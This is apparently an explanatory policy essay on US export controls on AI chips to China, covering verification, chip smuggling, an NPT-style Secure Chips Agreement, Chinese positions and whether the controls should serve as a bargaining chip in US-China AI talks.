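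The game therefore contradicts part of the case against denial, because the side that expects to lose has the most to gain from an agreement. But it supports the complaint about permanent inferiority, because China would do better to race than to accept an agreement that locked it into a position worth only 0.25. Denial can give China a reason to negotiate, but the terms still have to be better for China than a race it will probably lose.

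The leading country also has the most to gain from cheating, so China would need to inspect American data centers at least as closely as Americans inspected Chinese ones. Supporters of denial say little about this.

The results depend heavily on how each government values victory. If winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is still 10%, the agreement holds only when the cheater's chance of winning is below 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than to an AI. Dropping that assumption makes racing more attractive.

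Beliefs about danger matter as much as inspections. Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good", and a leader who believes that will set d close to zero. Amodei told ChinaTalk that only truly convincing evidence of danger to human civilization might persuade both powers to stop, and that people who want a pause should make producing that evidence their first priority.

### How chip controls affect verification

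Export controls make an agreement easier to check by concentrating chips in fewer countries. Scher and Thiergart noted that fewer governments then have to take part. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in. Most of the more technical methods of checking would need years of development.

Smuggling has the opposite effect. Barnett warned that smuggled chips may leave no formal record, and that enough of them could support a large unmonitored training run. The Institute for Progress estimates that 1 million H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, at least ten times what Barnett says a leading model may need. If stricter controls push more buyers to smuggle, the controls could preserve the American lead but make a later treaty harder to verify. A licensed sale to a known data center at least leaves a record of where the chips went.

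### The nuclear bargain and a chip agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known agreement that combines denial with rewards. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Article III allows members to export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards.

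Belfield proposed a similar Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries followed them. Only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. The supplier countries would first register every advanced chip and track it from the factory, and later make access depend on the agency's findings. Because so few countries make advanced chips, a small group could run the system.

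| | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement | Present US controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What suppliers withhold | Nuclear material and equipment without safeguards | Large quantities of advanced chips | Advanced chips, large rentals and chipmaking tools |
| How a country gets access | It accepts inspections and gives up nuclear weapons | It meets verified AI standards | BIS grants a license |
| What the strongest states promise | To negotiate toward disarmament | To follow the same standards | Nothing |

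Belfield's scheme is in one respect stricter on the strongest states than the NPT, because their own labs would have to meet the standards from the start. But suppliers could hardly punish the United States by withholding chips that American companies design. China would have to rely on inspections, or on the willingness of countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan to pressure Washington.

Belfield acknowledged that countries might see the agreement as unfair, as many see the NPT, and that it could encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking. He judged smuggling to be fairly small in 2024, which no longer looks right. He also thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely, because the two powers were hostile to each other, China objected to the controls and the United States feared espionage. But under his agreement, China would at least know how to regain access.

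Amodei has more recently proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to accept. The proposal could work well for the Gulf states or India, but it comes close to asking China to change its political system.

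The nuclear comparison is weakest on civilian use. Reactor fuel usually needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to help train a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart described a possible substitute: groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. These groups could send out text answers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Suppliers could offer them as the equivalent of civilian reactors if inspectors could ensure that nobody rewired them.

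China's own history with the NPT supports both sides. McGuire pointed out that China joined only in 1992, so a treaty can work for decades without China. But China had tested a bomb in 1964 and joined as one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognized, which gave it a privileged position. Its decision to join is therefore poor evidence that it would accept an agreement that kept it behind the United States.

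### Chinese views of the controls

China officially regards the controls as illegitimate. Xi Jinping announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the same week that BIS tightened its chip rules. The initiative opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a description that would cover Amodei's coalition. But China has its own controls on rare earths, which makes it harder to read the initiative as an objection to such measures in general.

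Chinese leaders present themselves as supporters of AI safety. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in November the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Beijing gave up little by making these statements, and they don't show that it would let inspectors into its data centers, but they make it harder to assume that China would reject all restraint.

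Chinese researchers and companies hold more varied views. Mallaby met academics and lab leaders in Beijing and company heads in Hangzhou, and found that keeping models in line with human intentions was a big subject of debate. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

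An American lead also seems to alarm people in China. After Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Such fear could make China more willing to negotiate, as the game suggests, or more determined to catch up.

### Trading the controls or dropping them first

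Supporters of keeping the controls as leverage in negotiations argue that a country should disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. If Washington equalized access to chips first, China could race from a stronger position and would have less reason to sign. Much of the diplomatic harm from the controls has also already happened, and lifting them would not undo all of it.

The opposing argument is that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, while trust is scarce. Lifting the controls would restore at least some trust, even if Beijing remembered them. But a goodwill gesture works only if the other side believes it will last, and Washington has reversed its chip policy several times.

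Recent events slightly favor the bargaining-chip side. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Beijing responded with import limits, and there is no public sign that it made any AI safety concession in return. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent won approval for the rule on remote access in November 2026, hours before he left for talks in China. Trump's efforts to win over Xi had delayed the rule for months.

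The talks went ahead anyway. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, and Bessent said the chip restrictions would stay. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the two leaders had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

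The controls evidently don't rule out modest cooperation. McGuire recalled that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union quietly cooperated on locks that prevented the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks served both sides without limiting either one's arsenal, and an AI hotline is a similar measure. A limit on training would be much harder, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

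If Washington ever offered China computing power as part of a treaty, renting out chips would be safer than delivering them, because a provider can cut off a Chinese customer as soon as inspectors find a violation. The customer would still keep any model it had already trained. Under the November rule, Washington could grant rental licenses in exchange for inspections.

Export controls work as a bargaining chip only if the United States is willing to relax them. Officials who want the largest possible lead will always have a reason to refuse, and if the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law this month, no president could offer China Blackwell-class chips before mid-2028.
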